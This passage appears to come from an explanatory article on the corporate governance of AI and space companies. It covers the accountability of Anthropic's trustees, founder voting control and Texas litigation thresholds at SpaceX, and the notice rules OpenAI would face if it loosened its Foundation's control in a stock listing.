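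Whitehead and Nash make a stronger argument about the trustees themselves. If the trustees neglect safety, outside shareholders can't vote them out, and the people best placed to overrule them are the founders and employees they are supposed to keep in check. The trustees also might not treat a technical safety dispute as a reason to dismiss anyone. Anthropic says they have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance in general than one for AI safety.

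The criticism is strongest at SpaceX, which has no trust or foundation to take the place of shareholders' votes. The usual argument for giving founders extra votes, that they allow a company to plan for the long term, is a reason to protect Musk from impatient investors, but it doesn't explain why directors should have no power to act if he deceives them. Going to court would also be difficult, because SpaceX has moved its legal home to Texas, where shareholders may need to own 3% of a company to bring a claim against its board. By Whitehead and Nash's figures, 3% of SpaceX is more than $50 billion in stock.

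OpenAI has not decided how much control its public shareholders would get. In September 2026 Altman ruled out a stock market listing that year, saying the company wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Jesse Fried, one of the two scholars who compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, told Fortune in June that if the structure lowered the price of a listing, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. OpenAI would have to give California 21 days' notice of any plan to weaken the Foundation's right to choose directors. California's list of changes that require notice does not include the bylaw that protects Altman, but Delaware's broader condition would probably cover a change to it.
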